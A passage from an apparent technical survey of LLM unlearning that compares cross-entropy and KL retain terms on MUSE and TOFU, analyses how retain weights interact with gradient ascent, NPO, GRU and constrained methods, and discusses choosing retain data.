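The preprint's text doesn't always match these numbers. It reports a utility loss of at least 24.2% for every method, but the two KL runs on news lost 18.5% and 17.4% relative to the retrained model. It also lists both cross-entropy combinations among the methods with complete utility loss, although they scored 27.3 and 40.5 on news. The appendix repeats the table's scores with confidence intervals, so the table is safer to rely on than the text.

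KL preserves more retained knowledge than cross-entropy in all four pairs, which supports the first half of a common reading of these results, that KL preserves more and forgets less. The evidence is weakest for NPO on news, where the 95% intervals for retained knowledge are 34.7 to 46.2 with cross-entropy and 39.8 to 51.1 with KL, and so mostly overlap. In the other three pairs the intervals don't overlap. They come from resampling the test questions and don't include variation between training runs.

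NPO with cross-entropy almost stopped the model from continuing news articles word for word, but the model still answered questions about them slightly better than the KL version did, though the intervals for forget knowledge overlap. On this corpus, cross-entropy looks much better for a publisher worried about copied text, but it has no advantage for someone who wants the facts removed.

On news, little of the damage was specific to the forget set. NPO with cross-entropy kept 85% of the original model's score on forget questions but only 73% on retain questions, so it lost more of the knowledge it was supposed to preserve than of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. NPO with KL kept 77% and 82%, and GA with cross-entropy kept 49% of each. A model retrained without the forget data would have kept 52% and nearly 100%. On books, unlearning with either term removed a larger share of the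 forget knowledge than of the retained knowledge.

The two KL runs on news, one with GA as the forget loss and one with NPO, also gave nearly identical results. The KL penalty may have outweighed both forget losses, or the two losses may have differed little in practice, since MUSE's code for NPO departs from the published loss. In either case, the KL results are weak evidence about NPO in particular.

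### Opposite signs of privacy leakage

On news, the leakage scores are strongly positive with cross-entropy, which means that the forget text has become less probable than text the model was never trained on. With KL, the scores are strongly negative, which means that the forget text still looks like training data.

These scores are easier to judge when converted back into the attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random forget passage and a random unseen passage in a given order. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, while values near 0 or 1 separate the two sets almost perfectly. The leakage score is the percentage difference from the retrained model's AUC, which was 0.47 on news. The cross-entropy runs therefore had AUCs of about 0.98 and 0.97, and both KL runs had about 0.02. Someone who knows which way to read the ranking can identify the forget set in all four models.

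So unlearning with the KL penalty barely hid the forget set, and unlearning with cross-entropy went so far that the forget set became detectable again. Shi and colleagues state in their ICLR 2025 abstract that only one of their eight algorithms avoids severe leakage. Their only unlearned model with a leakage score close to zero was the one trained with GA alone on news, which scored 5.2 on leakage and zero on retained knowledge.

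On books, all four combinations score below zero. Even GA alone, which reproduced nothing from the books and answered no questions about them, scored −25.0, so a negative score on this corpus evidently doesn't mean the text is still recoverable. Shi and colleagues note that differences between the forget and holdout texts can shift the baseline.

Later work partly supports the pattern on news. *GROM* (2026), which proposes a method without gradient training, reports leakage above 100 there for its gradient-difference and NPO baselines. The gradient-difference result agrees with the 108.1 for GA with cross-entropy. The NPO result is similar to the MUSE result for NPO with cross-entropy and far from the one with KL, but that alone doesn't establish which retain term the baseline used. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that results from Min-K% Prob, the attack behind this score, can vary considerably with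 the evaluation split. This variation is unlikely to change the sign of scores near the ends of the scale, but it makes the gap between −26.5 and −40.2 on books less reliable.

### When the MUSE runs stopped

A comparison of two retain terms also depends on when training ends, since a model that trains for longer usually forgets more of both what it should forget and what it should keep. Shi and colleagues describe a rule that stops training once the model's retained knowledge falls below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs, whichever comes first.

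On news, the original model's utility is 55.2 and the threshold is 55.0. On books, its utility is 66.9, already below the threshold of 74.5. Applied literally, the rule should end the books runs after one epoch and the news runs as soon as utility falls by more than 0.2 points, a difference far smaller than the confidence interval of either score.

The epochs that Shi and colleagues list don't fit the stated rule. Three of the four news runs with a retain term lasted all ten epochs. Under the rule, retained knowledge in each would have had to stay at 55.0 or above through the ninth epoch and then drop by about 10 points or more in the tenth. The KL runs on books lasted four and five epochs, so their scores would have had to rise above 74.5 after the first epoch, stay there, and then fall to 44.6 and 37.2 in a single epoch. The KL penalty is unlikely to have produced that pattern, because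 it pulls the model back towards a score of 66.9. Either the rule used differed from the one described, or the scores that triggered it were not the ones in the table.

The listed epochs rule out shorter runs as the explanation for KL's better retention. On news, both NPO runs were the same length. On books, the KL runs made four or five passes over the forget set and still retained much more than the cross-entropy runs did after one. At 65,536 tokens per update, one pass over the books takes about 17 updates, so the cross-entropy runs lost most of the knowledge they were meant to retain in that few updates.

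Training both models for the same number of epochs would not make the comparison fair, however. The same λ gives the two terms different strengths, and those strengths change during training because KL starts at zero while cross-entropy doesn't. After ten epochs, one model may have forgotten much more than the other. If it has also lost more utility, we can't tell from these two scores whether its retain term is worse or whether it is further along the same trade-off between forgetting and utility.

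### Comparing at equal retention

One remedy is to bring both models back to the same level of retained performance and then ask which has forgotten more. *Unlearning with control*, or UWC, does this by mixing weights. It belongs to the evaluation framework in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2025). Let θ_original be the weights before unlearning and θ_unlearned the weights after it:

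```
θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_unlearned
```

At α = 1 the mixed model is the unlearned model, and at α = 0 it is the original. For each unlearning method, the evaluator lowers α from 1 until the mixed model performs acceptably on retained data. The evaluator then compares how much knowledge of the forget set remains in each mixed model. A collapsed model needs an α close to zero, so mixing removes nearly all of its apparent forgetting. The procedure requires repeated evaluation but no further training.

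The target has to be a level that the original model can reach. On MUSE's books, the retrained model's 74.5 would be unsuitable because the mixture might never reach it, but a target slightly below the original's 66.9 would work. The ranking can also depend on the level chosen, so it's worth checking two or three. The mixture is a diagnostic model, and it may not behave like any checkpoint on the way from one set of weights to the other.

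MUSE's published scores allow only a rough comparison at equal retention. If every score changed linearly between the original and unlearned models, the better method would be the one that gained more points of forgetting for each point of retained knowledge lost.

| | Verbatim, news | Knowledge, news | Verbatim, books | Knowledge, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA + cross-entropy | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
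| GA + KL | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 3.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| NPO + KL | 3.2 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

KL does better in seven of the eight pairs. The exception is verbatim text on news with NPO, where cross-entropy had the 1.2. So "preserves more and forgets less" understates KL's performance on this benchmark, because it may well produce more forgetting for the same loss of retained knowledge.

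The calculation is too crude to replace a proper comparison, though it gives a reason to run one. Several of the gaps are too small to trust. For example, the ratio of 1.5 for NPO with KL on news divides by a loss of 9.8 points, and sampling error alone could change that loss by several points. The books columns are also unfair to cross-entropy. Its forget scores had already reached zero, so any further damage lowered retained knowledge without improving forgetting. A checkpoint from halfway through the first epoch might have looked much better. The calculation also assumes that scores change linearly, which real scores won't do.

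### A rule for choosing

The results are reasonably consistent with the idea that the choice depends on whether the retain set and the forget set are of the same kind. They are in TOFU, where cross-entropy with NPO did best at the larger forget sizes, and in MUSE's news corpus, where with NPO the two terms were close on everything except verbatim copying and the direction of leakage. They are not in the books corpus, where KL was clearly ahead. Three corpora are weak evidence for a pattern, and they differ in many other ways, but this pattern agrees with what the two losses do. Cross-entropy teaches the model the retain set, which is harmless only if that set resembles what the finished model should know.

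For a first run, this suggests:

- Use NPO or another bounded forget loss before comparing retain terms at all. Neither term made GA reliable on TOFU or MUSE.
- Start with retain cross-entropy if the retain set is a real sample of the data the original model was fine-tuned on, has the same format as the forget set, and the aim is to resemble a retrained model. It is also the better first choice when word-for-word copying is the main concern and the retained text is of the same kind.
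- Start with the KL penalty if the retain set differs in kind from the forget set, or if it stands in for training data that is no longer available. The same applies when the model's existing behaviour matters more than its fit to any particular text.
- If someone might test whether the forget set was ever in the training data, don't rely on either. Both left it almost perfectly detectable on news.

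After a first run with one term, it is worth running the other as well. In *GROM*, the gradient-based baselines took between 18 and 63 minutes on a single H100 for MUSE's two corpora, so a second run takes little time relative to the harm of choosing badly. The two terms are best compared at equal retention on questions that neither trained on, using several checkpoints from each run, including some from within the first epoch. If the gap is small, the comparison is worth repeating with at least three seeds.

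If neither term is clearly better by this point, cross-entropy is the practical choice because it is faster and uses less memory. Shi and colleagues timed one update with GA on eight A40 graphics cards at 6.05 seconds with cross-entropy and 7.58 seconds with KL. With NPO, the times were 7.59 and 9.11 seconds. KL made updates 20% to 25% slower, a little more than expected from the operation counts.

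A choice made this way holds for requests of roughly the size tested. On an extended news corpus, Shi and colleagues found that utility under GA, NPO and their regularized versions fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. Utility also tended to fall over four successive requests of 0.8 million tokens each. Anyone who chose a term by testing a single small request should compare the two terms again before using it for a much larger request or a long series of requests.

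## Setting the retain weight

The usual retain weight is 1. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the typical choice for GA with retain cross-entropy, and adds that the forget term still tends to dominate the updates. There is no mathematical reason to prefer 1. How much protection this weight gives depends on the forget loss and on implementation details that papers often omit.

### One shared parameter

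A model with one parameter, θ, is enough to show when a retain weight can stop GA. Suppose the model gives the forget answer a probability of σ(θ) and a retained answer a probability of σ(cθ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function. The forget margin is then θ and the retained margin is cθ. The positive constant c measures how strongly the retained answer depends on θ, which GA pushes down.

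With retain cross-entropy, the total loss is

```
L(θ) = log σ(θ) − λ · log σ(cθ)
     ≈ (λc − 1) · |θ|          for large negative θ
```

The approximation works because log σ(x) is close to x when x is large and negative. If λ is below 1/c, the loss falls without limit as θ falls, and the model loses both answers, but if λ is above 1/c, the loss eventually rises again. The threshold is 2 for c = 0.5 and 10 for c = 0.1, and both are above the usual weight of 1. A retained answer that depends only weakly on θ needs a larger weight because its loss grows more slowly than GA's loss falls.

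If the original model gives the retained answer probability q, the forward KL penalty grows as qc|θ|, so λ must exceed 1/(qc). This threshold is always higher than the one for cross-entropy, but only slightly if the original model has memorized the answer and q is near 1.

Reverse KL levels off at log(1/(1 − q)), which is about 2.1 for q = 0.88. GA's gain has no limit, so no finite weight on reverse KL can offset it. The limit on reverse KL is higher for a language model because the probability can move to a token to which the original model gave almost no probability. If that token's original probability was one in a million, the penalty at that position can reach at most 13.8.

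These thresholds describe the loss far from the original model. Near it, the result also depends on the starting point. The next table uses c = 0.5 and starts at θ = 4, where the forget answer has a probability of 0.982 and the retained answer 0.881. The thresholds are then 2 for cross-entropy and 2.27 for forward KL. Each entry gives the result of plain gradient descent with small steps.

| λ | With retain cross-entropy | With forward KL |
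|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | θ falls without limit | θ falls without limit |
| 1 | θ rises | θ falls without limit |
| 2 | θ rises | θ stops at 3.5 (forget probability 0.970) |
| 3 | θ rises | θ stops at 3.7 (forget probability 0.976) |

None of these weights is useful, because the model either loses everything or forgets almost nothing. With cross-entropy, any weight above 0.30 makes the forget answer more likely from the first step, because raising θ also improves the imperfect prediction of the retained answer. Forward KL has no gradient at the start, so θ always falls a little.

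The run with forward KL at λ = 2 also shows why a flat training curve can mislead. Its weight is below the threshold, so θ sits in a local minimum of a loss that has no lower bound. If a few noisy batches carried θ below about 1.1, it would fall without limit. GA with a retain term can therefore appear to converge in one experiment and diverge in another.

### A second parameter

Useful unlearning requires a way to change the forget answer without changing the retained one. Suppose the forget margin is θ + φ and the retained margin is still cθ. GA can then hold θ fixed and lower φ indefinitely, so the retain loss stays constant while the total loss falls without limit, whatever the value of λ.

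This does harm when the retain set leaves out text worth keeping. Suppose the model also knows some text outside the retain set, with a margin of θ + 0.1φ, and θ is fixed at 4. When φ reaches −100, the probability of that text has dropped from 0.98 to 0.002, but the retain loss does not reflect this drop. With steps of size 1, GA takes roughly 150 steps to reach that point, while NPO with β = 0.1 takes more than 70,000.

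NPO also removes the threshold. Neither its loss nor either retain term can go below zero, so the total loss has a lower bound for every positive weight. In the one-parameter model, NPO's gradient approaches zero as θ falls, while the gradients of cross-entropy and forward KL approach nonzero constants, so any positive weight on either retain term eventually stops θ from falling.

Reverse KL remains weak even with NPO. At β = 0.1, NPO's loss starts at 13.9 and can fall to zero, while the reverse KL in this example can rise to only 2.1. A model that has lost both answers therefore has a lower total loss than the original model for any λ below about 6.5. This is a good reason to check the direction of the KL penalty before tuning its weight.

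### What happened when the weight varied

Zhang and colleagues trained NPO with retain cross-entropy on TOFU's 10% forget set at weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Model utility rose with every increase, while forget quality rose up to a weight of 2 and then fell at 5. A weight of 2 was better than the usual 1 on both measures.

They attribute the rise to the retain term preserving answer templates, and suggest that the fall at a retain weight of 5 may occur because the NPO term is relatively smaller.

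They also remark that changing the weights doesn't change the effective learning rate, because AdamW is insensitive to the scale of the loss. This is almost exactly true if both terms are multiplied by the same factor. But raising λ alone turns the update toward retention without making it longer, so less of the update goes toward forgetting.

A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose the two gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and the optimizer gives every update the same length. The forget direction then receives 1/√(1 + λ²) of that length:

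| λ | Share of the update's length along the forget direction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.08 |

These figures are only approximate because AdamW rescales each weight separately, but they suggest that a run at λ = 5 would need more than twice as many updates as a run at λ = 2 to move equally far in the forget direction. Both runs had 120 updates. Forget quality may be lower at λ = 5 because the run was too short or because the retain term had stopped further forgetting. Training the λ = 5 model for longer would distinguish the two, since forget quality would improve only if the run had been too short.

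Larger forget sets needed larger weights. Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 5 for forgetting 50% of TOFU and 12 for forgetting 90%, and reported forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55 in both cases. Without tuning, forget quality at 50% was about 10^-3.

The useful retain weight rose from about 2 to 12 as the share of pairs to forget grew from 10% to 90%. Weighting the two sets by their sizes would have lowered it, since the ratio of retained to forget pairs fell from 9:1 to 1:9. A plausible reason for the rise is that a larger forget set means more updates per epoch and more shared structure for the forget loss to damage.

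The results for forgetting 50% and 90% of the data are weaker evidence than the sweep at 10%. Zhang and colleagues computed the truth ratios for the larger tasks on the standard 10% forget set, so forget quality covers only 20 of the 100 authors forgotten at 50% and the 180 forgotten at 90%. At 90%, the 400 remaining question-answer pairs are the ones TOFU uses to measure utility on retained authors, so three of the nine utility scores come from text the model was trained on through the retain term, which they gave a weight of 12. Still, a search that stopped at 5 would have missed that weight.

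### Why the same number means different things

A published λ is hard to reuse without the code, because some papers average token losses and others add them up. If the forget loss is a sum over T_f tokens and the retain loss is an average, then

```
T_f · (average forget loss) + λ · (average retain loss)
   = T_f · [ average forget loss + (λ / T_f) · average retain loss ]
```

AdamW largely cancels the factor T_f in front of the brackets, leaving a retain weight of λ/T_f. The table converts a stated weight of 1, assuming forget answers of 50 tokens and retained passages of 200 tokens.

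| Forget loss | Retain loss | Equivalent weight on per-token averages | Value when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | Averaged | λ | 1 |
| Summed | Summed | λ · T_r / T_f | 4 |
| Summed | Averaged | λ / T_f | 0.02 |
| Averaged | Summed | λ · T_r | 200 |

T_r is the length of the retained passage. The four values differ by a factor of 10,000, although all four papers could correctly report λ = 1. *Unlearning That Lasts* sums both losses over tokens, so longer retained passages strengthen its retain term. NPO's published formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, which is also a sum over tokens, while training libraries commonly average cross-entropy over tokens. Combining the two without adjustment gives the retain term much less influence on long answers than on short ones.

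The second normalization to check is in NPO's ratio r. The published loss computes one ratio per answer. If a script instead computes one per token and averages the resulting losses, the weight W hardly falls. When every token in a 100-token answer has dropped to 63% of its original probability, W is 0.02 under the published loss at β = 0.1, but 0.98 under the per-token version. This version of NPO is little more than GA until W falls to one half, which requires each token to become about 59,000 times less likely.

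A difference of this kind may be one reason MUSE's two KL runs on news scored almost the same. Anyone reusing MUSE's weight or its NPO results should first compare the ratio in its code with the published formula.

Batch composition can also change the effective retain weight. If a script averages the forget and retain losses separately, adding retained examples to each batch makes the retain gradient less noisy without changing λ. But if it puts 8 forget and 24 retained examples of similar length into one batch, reverses the sign of the forget losses and averages everything, the retain weight is 3. Taking two retain updates after every forget update roughly doubles the effective weight.

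Damage accumulates during unlearning, so a retain weight that looks safe over six updates, as in the earliest TOFU runs with two forgotten authors, may fail over 120. The KL penalty is especially sensitive to the number of updates because it grows only as the model drifts from the original.

Some papers attach λ to the forget loss, or describe it as if they did. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) multiply the retain loss by λ, but write that small values may leave forgetting incomplete and large ones may harm retention. These effects are reversed for their equation, since a larger λ gives retention more weight.

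### Correcting the gradient at each step

Instead of fixing λ in advance, a method can calculate how much of the retain gradient each update needs. Gradient Rectified Unlearning, or GRU, computes the forget gradient g_f and the retain gradient g_r separately. If their inner product is negative, a small step along the forget gradient would raise the retain loss. GRU then removes the conflicting part:

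```
g_new = g_f + κ · g_r,     κ = max( −⟨g_f, g_r⟩, 0 ) / ‖g_r‖²
```

So κ acts as a retain weight that changes at every step. To first order, it is the smallest weight at which a small step doesn't increase the retain loss. If the gradients don't conflict, κ is zero.

In the one-parameter model, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so GRU cancels the update. In the two-parameter model, it blocks movement in θ but leaves φ free. GRU therefore doesn't give GA a lower bound, and text outside the retain set is still at risk.

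In GRU, Wang and colleagues smooth the retain gradient over recent batches and cap the length of the corrected gradient. Storing the smoothed gradient takes as much memory as another copy of the trained weights. Their guarantee covers plain gradient steps, but their experiments use AdamW, whose rescaling can bring back some of the conflict that GRU removed.

The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 10% forget set. They report forget quality as a logarithm. The values are consistent with the natural logarithm, which puts the usual threshold of 0.05 at −3.0.

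| Method | Log forget quality, alone | With GRU | Utility, alone | With GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | −14.4 | −12.2 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| GA + cross-entropy | −13.9 | −11.8 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| NPO | −8.7 | −2.5 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | −12.6 | −2.9 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| NPO + KL | −9.4 | −2.1 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

GRU improved both scores in every row, and all three NPO combinations passed the threshold with it. But the gain for NPO with cross-entropy may partly reflect a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues trained for five epochs, while Zhang and colleagues trained for ten, reported the best epoch, and got the same combination above 0.05 without GRU.

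On WMDP, adding GRU to NPO with retain cross-entropy raised MMLU accuracy from 47.2% to 50.3%, compared with 58.1% for the original model. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 27.1% to 26.4%. On MUSE, the same addition raised the retained-knowledge score from 23.6 to 30.7, still far below the original model's 69.4.

It is most useful to compare unlearned models at equal utility, which can be set by mixing each one with the original model. Wang and colleagues did this with Phi-1.5 and the 10% forget set. When they restored utility to 85% of its original level, log forget quality was −31.9 for NPO and −15.2 for NPO with GRU. At 95%, the scores were −38.2 and −20.8. Adding GRU gives a better trade-off here, but none of these models comes close to matching the retrained model.

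GRU also adds two settings, the amount of smoothing and the cap on the gradient. Wang and colleagues searched 12 values of the first and 7 of the second, and chose different values for different models and benchmarks. The cap now controls much of the trade-off between forgetting and utility that λ controlled before. For GA with GRU on the 5% forget set, changing only the cap moved log forget quality from −29.7 to −3.0 and utility from 0.63 to 0.51.

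*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* replaces the weight with a limit on the directions an update may take. It inserts small trainable matrices into the model and restricts their changes to directions in which the model's internal representations of the retain set have little strength, as defined by a threshold γ. For an update of a given size, the change to the retained representations is at most proportional to √γ. The threshold still requires tuning, because lowering it protects those representations better but leaves fewer directions for forgetting. If the forget set has no component in the remaining directions, no permitted update can affect it.

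### Setting a limit on the retain loss

Entesari and colleagues let the user choose how much retain loss to accept. Their method minimizes the forget loss subject to a budget ε:

```
L_retain(θ) ≤ ε,     ε = (1 + α) · L_retain(original model)

after each update:   λ ← max( 0, λ + η_λ · (L_retain − ε) )
```

The weight λ stays fixed for the first few warm-up epochs. After that, it rises while the retain loss is over budget and falls while the loss is under budget, to zero if necessary. For example, with a budget of 0.5, a retain loss of 0.9 and a step size η_λ of 0.5, λ rises by 0.2. The method is called primal-dual because it updates the model and the weight on the constraint together.

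A budget is easier to interpret than a weight, but α doesn't transfer between retain sets either, because the increase it allows is proportional to the original model's loss. With α = 0.1, if the original model has memorized the retain set and has a loss of 0.05 per token, the allowed increase is 0.005, which is hardly any change. On ordinary text with a loss of 2.5, the allowed increase is 0.25, which raises perplexity by 28%. A KL budget has to be a fixed amount, because the KL penalty is zero for the original model and a proportional budget would also be zero.

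A budget doesn't make GA safe. In the two-parameter model, φ can fall forever without using any of it. Entesari and colleagues avoid this problem with a forget loss that is bounded below. At each position in a forget answer, the loss is the squared gap between the largest logit and the average logit. It reaches zero when the model gives every token the same probability.

Their results for Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU's 10% forget set are below. "Forget success" is a harmonic mean that rises as the forget answers become less likely, generated answers overlap less with them, and the truth ratio increases.

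| Model | Utility | Forget success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.660 | 0.083 |
| Retrained | 0.645 | 0.694 |
| GA + cross-entropy, λ = 1 | 0.529 | 0.583 |
| NPO, λ = 1 | 0.514 | 0.676 |
| Primal-dual method | 0.680 | 0.914 |

The primal-dual method has the highest scores, but its forgetting score of 0.914 is much further from the retrained model's 0.694 than NPO's is. A developer who wants the information gone may still prefer the higher score, while one who wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the data should prefer a score close to 0.694. The primal-dual method's answers were also less fluent, scoring 7.8 out of 10 compared with 9.7 for the retrained model, when Entesari and colleagues used a language model as the judge.

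On MUSE's news corpus with Llama 2 7B, the method forgot more than GA with cross-entropy but retained less, with a retained score of 0.40 against 0.48. The original model scored 0.56. With Llama 2 13B, GA with cross-entropy retained more than the method (0.49 against 0.45) and forgot about as much. The budget applies to the training loss, so it doesn't guarantee a particular score on questions.

These comparisons change the forget loss and the weighting method at once, and they keep every baseline at λ = 1. They show that the whole method can work well, but not how much the changing weight contributes.

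### Tracing the trade-off

Another approach is to train several models with different weights, since no single weight is correct, and measure how much utility is lost for each gain in forgetting. *Unlearning That Lasts* gives the forget and retain losses separate weights, λ_F and λ_R. With AdamW, the result depends mainly on the ratio λ_R/λ_F. Each ratio produces one model, and so one point on a plot of forgetting against utility.

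A model belongs on the trade-off curve if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The sweep of GRU's cap on the gradient gives an example, here with NPO on TOFU's 5% forget set and Llama-2-7B:

| Cap on the gradient | Log forget quality | Utility | On the curve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −18.8 | 0.580 | Yes |
| 0.1 | −12.9 | 0.557 | Yes |
| 1 | −9.0 | 0.522 | Yes |
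| 2 | −9.5 | 0.552 | Yes |
| 10 | −10.0 | 0.531 | No, 2 is better on both |

Raising the cap from 1 to 2 increases utility by 0.03 and slightly lowers forget quality. Someone who tried only 1 and 10 would have missed this setting. Differences of this size may come from chance, so choosing between close settings requires repeated runs.

*Unlearning That Lasts* also explains why some problems persist at every retain weight in a sweep. Its method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea". Both the forget and retain losses use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average and has an upper limit. The retain loss compares the model with the original, so its gradient starts at zero, as with the KL penalty, and no retain weight can balance a large forget gradient in the first update.

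The forget loss must therefore start gently. Let q_k be the model's probability for the next token of the refusal. The combined absolute size of the logit gradients is

```
KL to the refusal:                2 · (1 − q_k)
Jensen-Shannon to the refusal:    q_k · (1 − q_k) · log( (1 + q_k) / q_k )
```

At q_k = 0.001, these are 2.0 and 0.007. When *Unlearning That Lasts* used KL for both losses, the forget gradient was much larger than the retain gradient early in training, and the quality of the model's ordinary answers dropped and didn't recover. With JensUn, the two gradients stayed similar in size and quality remained stable. JensUn reduced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on a set of less prominent facts to 0%, even when the evaluation counted a fact as remembered if any of several phrasings elicited it.

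JensUn's forget loss differs from NPO's, so retain weights tuned for JensUn don't transfer to NPO. With a KL penalty, the first updates should be small. Zhang and colleagues kept them small without changing λ by raising the learning rate gradually over the first epoch.

### A tuning procedure

The following procedure assumes a bounded forget loss. With GA, the choice of weight can't rule out collapse.

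1. **Fix the units.** Average both losses per token where the forget loss allows it, and write down how the code handles sums, padding and batch ratios. For NPO, keep the published whole-answer ratio inside the loss and divide the result by a typical answer length.

2. **Measure the gradients.** On 10 or 20 batches, compute the forget and retain gradients separately, and record their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For cross-entropy, do this at the original model. For a KL penalty, first run a few forget updates on a temporary copy, because the retain gradient is otherwise zero. With LoRA, only the gradients of the added matrices matter.

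3. **Choose a central value.** The ratio ‖g_f‖/‖g_r‖ is the weight that makes the two contributions equally long. GRU's formula gives the smaller weight that just prevents a first-order rise in retain loss, which is this ratio multiplied by minus the cosine. If the lengths are 2 and 0.5 and the cosine is −0.3, the two values are 4 and 1.2. Starting between them is reasonable, though neither predicts the final result.

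4. **Sweep on a log scale.** Try about 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 times the central value, plus a run at λ = 0 as a control. Save several checkpoints from each run, and train the runs with the largest weights for longer, since they may only be slower to forget. If the best result is at either end of the range, extend it. Otherwise, add one or two values around the best.

5. **Measure the gradients again halfway through.** NPO's gradient shrinks as forgetting proceeds and the KL gradient grows, so the balance may have changed severalfold. If the retain gradient is already dominant while the forget answers are still likely, the weight is too high or the learning rate is falling too soon.

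6. **Select on held-out data.** Before looking at the results, set a minimum for utility, such as 95% of the original model's score. Among the checkpoints that meet it, choose the one that forgets most. Use retained questions and forget questions that played no part in training, and keep a further set of both for the final report. Zhang and colleagues' weights of 5 and 12 show what is possible with tuning, but a score on the same questions that guided the choice will tend to be too optimistic.

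If the model can't meet the minimum and forget enough at any weight, a finer sweep is unlikely to help. A lower learning rate, a different forget loss or better retain data is more likely to work. A request much larger than the one used for tuning calls for at least a new sweep, since the useful weight on TOFU rose about sixfold as the forget set grew from 10% to 90%.

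## Choosing the retain data

A retain term protects only what the retain set represents, however large the term's weight. The table lists four sources of retain data, starting with the one closest to the forget set and ending with text generated by the original model.

| Retain data | What it protects | Cost | Term to start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the same training data | What the model learned alongside the forget set | Very little if the developer still has the data | Cross-entropy |
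| Neighbour data | Facts and question forms close to the forget set | Collecting and screening for every request | Cross-entropy if the answers are verified and in the forget set's format, otherwise KL |
| General corpus | Fluency and broad knowledge | A download | KL |
| Text from the original model | Its usual way of answering, including its errors | Writing prompts and generating answers | Cross-entropy after screening, otherwise either |

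A company that fine-tuned a model on its own records usually still has the records it wants the model to retain. Under the earlier rule, cross-entropy suits these records because they are the same kind of data as the forget set. When the knowledge to be removed comes from pretraining, the full retain set is rarely available. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* attributes this to storage, privacy and access constraints, and uses a mixture of neighbour data and WikiText instead. Some methods, such as *SHRED* (2026), don't use a retain set.

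Neighbour data can be close to the forget set in several ways. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) uses the example of Benedetto Varchi, a historian born in Florence. Florence is a linked entity, Petrarch is a neighbour in the same domain, and "When was Donald Trump born?" is a neighbour in phrasing, because the forget set contains the same question about Varchi.

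Cross-entropy on a general corpus such as WikiText would train a chat model to write encyclopedia articles, a problem the KL penalty avoids. With only this kind of text, neither term directly covers how the model responds to users' questions, so it helps to include some instructions and answers in the retain data.

Text from the original model almost removes the difference between the terms. If the next token y is sampled from the original model's own distribution p0, the average cross-entropy gradient is

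```
average of (p − e_y) over y drawn from p0   =   p − p0
```

which is the forward KL gradient. KL is less noisy because it uses all of p0 at each position instead of one sampled token. The equality requires ordinary sampling. If the developer always takes the most likely token, cross-entropy makes the model more certain than it was.

Cross-entropy and KL differ again if the developer screens the samples. In the earlier three-token example, the original model gave the tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose token 1 is a name to forget and the developer discards every sample that contains it. The remaining samples continue with tokens 2 and 3 about 75% and 25% of the time. Cross-entropy on these samples trains the model away from the name, while KL on the same samples still pulls the name's probability back towards 0.6.

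Generating neighbour questions for the retain set takes a moderate number of queries. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask a model repeatedly about a person, keep the names that recur, and ask again about those names. This builds a graph of what the model associates with the person, which they use to write both forget and neighbour questions. At ten queries a round, famous people needed about 88 rounds each on average (roughly 880 queries), and TOFU's invented authors about 14 (roughly 140 queries).

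### Why close data also slow forgetting

The two-parameter model from the previous section shows the downside of being close to the forget answer. The forget answer has a margin of θ + φ, and a neighbouring answer has a margin of θ + aφ, where a runs from 0 (no dependence on φ) to 1 (the same margin as the forget answer).

If the retain set contains only general text that depends on θ, unlearning can lower φ without changing θ. Each unit decrease in φ then lowers the forget margin by 1 and the neighbour's margin by a. If the retain set contains the neighbour text instead, θ has to rise by a for each unit decrease in φ to keep the neighbour's margin constant, so the forget margin falls by only 1 − a.

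| a | Neighbour's loss without protection | Forget margin's fall with the neighbour protected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Protecting the neighbours that most need it therefore also slows forgetting the most. At a = 1, the model can't forget one answer and keep the other. In a real model nobody knows a in advance, so researchers have tried to guess it from subject, phrasing and links between entities.

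### Phrasing and linked entities

Similar phrasing may be the best of these guides to choosing retain data. Bushipaka and colleagues cite an earlier study of entity unlearning, which found that performance fell most on retained questions phrased like the forget questions. That study used questions about ten prominent people, written from Wikipedia and limited to those the model could answer. It compared retained questions about three groups: people in the same profession as the target, people whose Wikipedia pages and the target's link to each other, and unrelated people asked about in the same words.

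To measure phrasing, the study replaced names and dates with placeholders and counted the edits needed to turn one question into the other:

```
similarity = 1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the longer question)
```

Questions counted as similarly phrased if their similarity was at least 0.75, while the other two groups contained only questions at 0.4 or below. For example, "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" have a similarity of 0.88 because they differ by two edits in 17 characters. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenters adjusted training until every method caused about the same amount of forgetting. Performance fell much more on the similarly phrased questions than on either of the other groups. Using similarly phrased questions as the retain set protected that group best, and it protected each of the other groups at least as well as retaining that group's own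 kind of data did.

This makes sense for question-answer data, because unlearning 20 questions of the form "When was X born?" repeatedly lowers the probability of dates after that wording, whoever X is. The result is less informative about unlearning articles or books, where no single template dominates.

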